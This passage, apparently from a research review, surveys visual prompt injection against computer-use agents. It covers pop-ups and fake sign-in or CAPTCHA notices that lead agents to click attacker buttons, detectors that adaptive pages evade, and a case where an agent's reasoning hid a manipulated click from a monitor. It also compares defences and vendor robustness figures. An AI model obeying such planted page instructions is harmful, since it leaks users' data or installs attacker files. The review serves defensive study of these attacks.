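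They then examined 50 pieces of reasoning from successful attacks on each kind of OSWorld agent. Screenshot agents mentioned the coordinates or tag from the instruction 88% of the time, and Set-of-Mark agents did so 90% of the time. Screenshot agents mentioned the "OK" banner 52% of the time and the hook only 2% of the time, while Set-of-Mark agents mentioned the hook 62% of the time and the banner 6%. Set-of-Mark agents may mention the hook so often because they get it twice, in the image and in the ALT text.

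This written reasoning doesn't reliably show what causes the click. Screenshot agents rarely mentioned the hook, but replacing it with a guess reduced the share of steps on which they clicked from 93% to 54%.

Some of the reasoning didn't mention the pop-up. On Delta's website, an agent correctly planned to click the "From" field to change the departure city. It then produced code that clicked the coordinates given in the pop-up, with a comment describing them as the "From" field. A monitor that checked only the reasoning for signs of manipulation would have found nothing wrong.

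### Looking inside the model

Zhang and colleagues tested only commercial models, so they couldn't examine what happened inside them. In *LaSM*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025) examined open models, mainly Qwen2-VL-7B. They measured how strongly each of that model's 28 layers attends to a pop-up's close and confirm buttons. The attention patterns for right and wrong choices were much the same up to about layer 21, then diverged.

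Their results also support the idea that pop-up text relevant to the user's request misleads the model. Without a defense, Qwen closed 18.9% of pop-ups with unrelated text and 14.8% of those with text that matched the request. A LLaVA model closed 68.6% and 60.8%, respectively. These differences are small, but they are in the same direction as the attention hook results.

Yan and colleagues call misdirected attention a core vulnerability, but their own intervention makes its role less clear. Increasing both the attention and feed-forward weights in the middle layers by 10% raised Qwen's rate of closing pop-ups from 8% to 85% on one set of screenshots. Increasing the attention weights alone lowered the rate to 1%. Attention shifts when the model makes a mistake, but that doesn't establish that the shift causes the mistake.

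### When the pop-ups failed

Zhang and colleagues found three common reasons why pop-up attacks failed. Sometimes the agent concluded from its earlier steps that it had already finished the task or that the task was impossible. Sometimes the user had asked for information that was already on the page, so the agent had little reason to click a button. And when the user named a familiar tool, such as the terminal, the agent tended to type the commands instead of clicking.

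Delaying the pop-ups until after the seventh step reduced clicks on them a little, from 93% to 80% of steps for the screenshot agent and from 92% to 88% for the Set-of-Mark agent. The researchers think the record of normal steps in the agent's memory made it more robust.

### Would people really ignore them?

Zhang and colleagues assume that people would typically recognize and ignore these pop-ups, but they didn't test this with people. NC State's *New Study Highlights Risk of Fake Popup Warnings for Internet Users* describes a 2008 experiment in which students clicked "OK" on fake warnings 63% of the time, even though they knew that some of what they saw would be false. But those warnings closely imitated real Windows messages, while a box with instructions to click at a pair of screen coordinates would look odd to almost anyone.

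More recent studies compare agents and people on *dark patterns*, designs that manipulate users, such as preselected extras or fake countdowns. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) found that these steered agents in more than 70% of tasks and people in 31%. They suggest that agents are vulnerable because they tend so strongly to follow instructions, and cite the pop-up study in support. But in *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided 67.5% of dark patterns and the best agent avoided 68.3%. People fell for about a third of the designs in both studies, so the results differ mainly on agents. Neither study tested pop-ups like those of Zhang and colleagues.

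### Warnings in the prompt

The researchers first added a general warning to the agents' standing instructions, telling them to ignore pop-ups. This had almost no effect. The agents clicked pop-ups in 96%, 93% and 60% of steps in the three settings, compared with 93%, 92% and 62% before. Zhang and colleagues think the agents couldn't tell pop-ups from other items on the screen.

A more specific warning also told the agent to ignore instructions to click. It cut clicks by about a quarter on average, but all of the improvement was on OSWorld, where the click rate fell to 52% for the screenshot agent and 72% for the Set-of-Mark agent. On VisualWebArena, the rate stayed at 60%. Such a warning may also make an agent ignore legitimate instructions.

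Repeating the warning at every step worked much better, though the researchers tried this only with the GPT-4 Turbo screenshot agent on OSWorld. The agent then clicked pop-ups at just 5.9% of steps, but it completed only 8% of tasks, compared with 2% under attack without the defense and 18% with no pop-ups. The researchers suggest that so much emphasis on safety made the agent worse at planning and at finding items on the screen. Removing the words "Please click" and leaving the coordinates was also enough to weaken the defense, raising the number of tasks with a click from 16 (32%) to 22 (44%).

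Yan and colleagues had more success with a warning that made the model reason before acting. With this prompt, Qwen closed 96% of pop-ups with unrelated text, compared with 40% with a plain warning and 19% with none. LLaVA's rate fell from 69% with no warning to 29% with the plain one, but this may be an artifact of the scoring. The plain warning told the model not to click any button in the pop-up, but the researchers counted a defense as successful only if the model clicked the close button.

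### Training, filters and supervision

Zhang and colleagues doubt that prompts will be enough. They compare agents to employees who need training to recognize phishing emails, and propose training models to put legitimate instructions ahead of distractions on the screen. They also suggest stronger content filters in browsers and separate modules that check what the agent observes for malicious instructions. But they don't expect filters to catch every attack, and would prefer models that recognize the danger without outside help.

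The paper's last proposal is that people supervise agents carefully. This is hard to reconcile with the reason given for using visible pop-ups, that agents will often work unsupervised. Still, supervision would probably work better against pop-ups than against EIA, since a user who looks at the screen can see the pop-up.

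## Do newer agents still fall for these attacks, and which defences help?

Agents built on some of the newest models rarely click planted pop-ups, but agents built on other models from 2026 still click most of them. In *ANGLER*, which offers the clearest comparison, Huang, Lu and colleagues attacked agents running on eight models. The agents worked on nine test websites imitating services such as GitHub, Slack and Walmart, and received both the accessibility tree and a screenshot.

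The researchers planted instructions in ordinary page text, pop-ups, warning banners and ads. Each included a button or link to another page of the site, which contained more planted instructions for completing the attacker's task, such as sending a message or changing an account setting. *Engagement* here means the agent clicked the planted button or link. An attack succeeded only if the attacker's change was still in place when the agent stopped. A program checked this from the state of the website.

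| Backbone model | Engagement, all planted content | Engagement, pop-ups | Attacker's goal achieved, pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1% | 75.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 41.1% | 69.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 47.4% | 69.7% | 18.6% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 59.5% | 63.1% | 37.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
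| All eight models | 43.5% | 52.4% | 17.1% |

Qwen3.7-Flash and GLM-5V-Turbo came out in 2026, as did GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a recent model isn't necessarily resistant. Without attacks, the eight models completed 62% of their legitimate tasks on average, and none completed fewer than 41%, so lack of ability can't explain engagement rates as low as 2% or 4%.

After many of the clicks, the agent still did not complete the attacker's goal, perhaps because about a third of these goals took at least ten actions, which gave the agent many chances to get lost or return to the user's task.

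The study's overall success rate of 20.4% is a misleading measure of attacks through web pages because it includes runs in which the attacker added text to the user's own request, which a website can't do. These runs account for nearly all the successes against the two most resistant models. Attacks on GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 9.7% of the time overall, but the rate was 32.5% for text in the request and at most 0.5% for any kind of page content. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the overall rate was 15.2% and the highest rate for any kind of page content was 2.3%.

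The attacks were also fairly limited, because a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the variations and could change only things like wording, timing, placement and simple styling. Better-written variations might get more clicks from the most resistant models.

### Notices that look ordinary

Attacks succeeded much more often when Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, used the kind of notice people see every day. (This is a different team from the one behind the 2024 pop-up study.) The notices in their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, ask the user to prove they are human, sign in, allow notifications or add a browser extension. Nothing in the text is suspicious, but the button leads to a file download, a fake sign-in page or a page that asks for a permission. The link's address is in the page's HTML but doesn't appear in the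 screenshot.

The researchers measured how far each attack got:

- *Diversion* means that the agent reached the attacker's page.
- *Engagement* means that it clicked, typed or otherwise interacted there. A click on the original notice, which counts as engagement in ANGLER, is closer to diversion here.
- *Compromise* means that it requested the file, typed something into the sign-in form or granted the permission.

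The tests used two agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The browser agent received a screenshot and a list of the page's interactive items. Without a defense, it reached the attacker's page (diversion) in every run that had one and interacted with it (engagement) in 85% of those runs. The compromise rate over all runs was higher, at 89%, because it also counts the download attacks, which had no further page and needed only a click on the notice. The computer-use agent saw only screenshots, and its rates were 93% for diversion, 93% for engagement and 92% for compromise.

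A sign-in run counted as a compromise if the agent typed anything into the form, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent would give away a real password.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models explains part of the difference, since AdaptiveVPI tested none of the large closed ones. But both studies tested Qwen3-VL models, and the results still differ. In ANGLER, Qwen3-VL clicked 69% of pop-ups but achieved the attacker's goal in only 8% of runs.

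The design of the attacks probably explains much of that gap. AdaptiveVPI's attacks needed one click or a few simple actions, while many of ANGLER's needed a long series of correct steps. AdaptiveVPI also showed each notice over a static image of the real website, with a single button, so an agent that ignored the notice had little else to click. On a working site, an agent could often close such a notice or work around it.

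Pages that compromised the Qwen agents also compromised agents built on two other open models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, more than 80% of the time. Neither study tested the newest closed models on these notices. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 may be less cautious about a sign-in prompt than about a pop-up that interrupts the task with an odd demand, because users often want to sign in.

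### Four kinds of defense

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tried several defenses on their notices. They also tried them on pop-ups from VPI-Bench, an earlier benchmark by Cao, Lim and colleagues in which the pop-up openly states the malicious task. These are the compromise rates when the attacker used the same pages against every defense:

| Defense | Ordinary notices, browser agent | Ordinary notices, computer-use agent | Explicit pop-ups, browser agent | Explicit pop-ups, computer-use agent (downloads only) |
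|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 92% | 35% | 83% |
| Warning in the prompt (three versions) | 89–94% | 97–99% | 35–38% | 67–69% |
| Worked examples | 91% | 37% | 36% | 0% |
| WARD, a page detector (two sizes) | 87–89% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| SnapGuard, a page detector | 16% | 24% | 0% | 17% |
| DeAction, an action check | 70% | 61% | 0% | 33% |

The 35% attack success rate for explicit pop-ups understates how vulnerable the undefended browser agent was, because it tried to follow the pop-up in 99% of runs. It succeeded in 59 of 63 runs when the attack required only uploading a file, but in just 1 of 108 when it also had to delete or edit one. A more capable agent that followed pop-ups as often would do more damage.

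None of the three warnings, including the one from the 2024 pop-up study, protected agents against the ordinary notices. This is not surprising, since a warning about malicious instructions helps little when the instruction looks legitimate.

The worked examples follow a method that Yang and colleagues had used successfully against EIA. The examples helped the computer-use agent a lot, mainly because it learned from them to dismiss notices about notifications and browser extensions and to refuse to enter passwords. They didn't help the browser agent, but the reason is unclear because the two agents saw somewhat different page layouts.

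SnapGuard got the best results in the table without recognizing deception. It checks screenshots for low visual complexity and for phrases that call for action, and nearly all its alarms came from the complexity check. Most of the browser agent's screenshots fell below the complexity threshold because they happened to have plain borders. With the computer-use agent, 77% of runs reached the attacker's page, and SnapGuard stopped all of them before the agent interacted with the page because it was almost empty. When the button started a download, there was no such page to flag, and about 73% of those runs still ended in compromise.

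DeAction compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks those that don't fit. It caught clicks on notifications and browser extensions, which had nothing to do with tasks such as finding a cheap hotel. But it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser agent and 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. None of the detectors raised an alarm on these harmless pages, half of which had a cookie banner and half of which had no notice. The researchers ran DeAction on Qwen3-VL-8B instead of its original model, so the original version might do better.

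Attackers who adapted their pages to the defense in use did better still, with compromise rates that averaged about 92% for both agents.

### Can a detector learn to spot the notices?

WARD did poorly on ordinary notices, although its developers, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), found it almost perfect on the 2024 attacks. The detector is a small vision-language model that reads the user's request, the HTML and the screenshot. It runs alongside the agent, so it adds no delay. They trained it on about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless.

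WARD flagged every page in the test sets taken from the 2024 pop-up study and from EIA. When it ran alongside agents on WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks, it wrongly flagged only about 0.25% of 7,605 harmless steps.

Large general-purpose models did nearly as well when Cao and colleagues asked them to classify the same pages. GPT-5.4 caught 99.6% of the pop-up pages and all of the EIA pages. So a model used only to detect these attacks can recognize them fairly easily, provided its input includes the part of the page that contains the attack. BrowseSafe, which reads only text, caught 95% of the EIA pages but none of the pop-ups.

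AdaptiveVPI's notices are harder to detect because a genuine notice can use the same words. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues showed this by training the larger version of WARD on their attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every attack, but it also flagged many harmless notices. When they replaced the planted instructions with legitimate notices and removed the harmful links, it flagged 39% of the pages for the computer-use agent and 77% for the browser agent, up from 1% before retraining. On harmless versions of VPI-Bench's pop-ups, its false alarm rate rose from zero to between 42% and 46%.

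Real and fake notices differ in where their buttons lead, so checking the destination would help tell them apart. The check would still need some judgment, because many legitimate sites send people to another domain to sign in.

### Planning before looking

The defenses discussed so far all rely on a model detecting that something is wrong. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) instead limit what a page can do to an agent that fails to detect an attack. They adapt CaMeL, an earlier design for agents that use text-based tools, to computer use.

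The design splits the agent in two. A planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent looks at any screen. To book the flight to Lisbon, for example, the program might open the airline's site, check for a cookie banner, click its button if there is one, find the destination field and type "Lisbon". A second model looks at the screen while the program runs, but it can only return the details the program requests, such as whether a banner is visible or where a field is, and the planner never sees them.

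Since the planner can't react to what happens, its plans have to cover many possibilities. They averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, and about half of each plan went unused in a given run.

This guarantees *control flow integrity*, meaning the agent performs only the actions in the plan, and only under the conditions the plan sets. If a page contains an instruction to email the user's password to a stranger, the agent won't follow it, however persuasive it is, because the plan has no such step.

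A deceptive button can still mislead the second model about where to click, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. They put a fake cookie notice inside an ad banner, and when the program requested the position of the cookie button, the model returned the position of the fake one. The plan included the click but couldn't specify what was at that position, so the agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

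Foerster and colleagues tried to detect these attacks by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure. The comparison worked for simple image ads, where the structure contained the label "Advertisement", but failed for HTML5 ads, where the attacker could replace the label. A second vision model had trouble telling fake cookie notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate clicks.

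The study did not test this design against EIA, but by the same reasoning, a planted field could probably still collect the user's name, because the plan would include typing the name and the second model would choose the field. The version of EIA that steals the whole request should fail, though, if the planner has already set the exact text to type.

The defended agent completes far fewer tasks. In the study's main result, the design retains up to 57% of the performance of a large closed model. That figure is based on 109 OSWorld tasks that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence, and it counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the defended agent completed 28%. Five attempts help only if something can identify the successful one, and they don't suit tasks that should be done only once, such as buying a plane ticket.

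The study also reports a 19% improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS, but this too depends on allowing three attempts. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Better planners should help, because task success depended much more on the planner than on the model that interpreted the screen.

### What the developers report

Developers' own tests also show large improvements, though they measure different things. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave results for an agent operating a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

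Claude Opus 5, a later model, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios Anthropic tested. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists computer use among the areas where Opus 5 improved most on its predecessor.

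Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random, and they can keep trying until one works.

OpenAI's figures cover instructions hidden in content such as emails, files and code, as well as web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average attack success rates between 2.94% and 3.77% for the three GPT-5.6 models. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, writes that OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness to such attacks for GPT-6 Sol in October, which suggests that about 2.9% succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

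Google has disclosed less. When it added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash, it said it had trained the model to resist prompt injection, but it published no test results to support this, according to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*.

These numbers can't be used to rank the companies, because each used its own attacks, agents and number of attempts. ANGLER, an outside check, tested both GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same websites with the same attack method, and found similarly low success rates for attacks in page content.

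### Checks before risky actions

Developers also add protection outside the model. Anthropic tests its Chrome extension with and without such safeguards, against an attacker that combines many known techniques. In Chrome, Google uses a second Gemini model to check each action before it reaches the browser. CaMeL partly inspired this design, according to Google's *Chrome Security*. However, the agent's main model still reads the page as it works, so the second model is closer to DeAction than to a plan written in advance.

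Some of Google's protections depend on the developer who builds the agent. Google's *Computer use* describes a scanner that checks screenshots for hidden instructions, but developers have to turn it on. *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* describes controls that keep the model from completing high-risk actions on its own. Developers can have the agent refuse such actions or ask the user to confirm them.

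Google's examples of high-risk actions include bypassing CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out bots. An agent with this control might therefore stop at AdaptiveVPI's requests to prove that the user is human, which were among its most effective notices. It would be less likely to stop at a button that seems only to dismiss a cookie banner. As with EIA, a confirmation helps only if it shows the user where the data will go.
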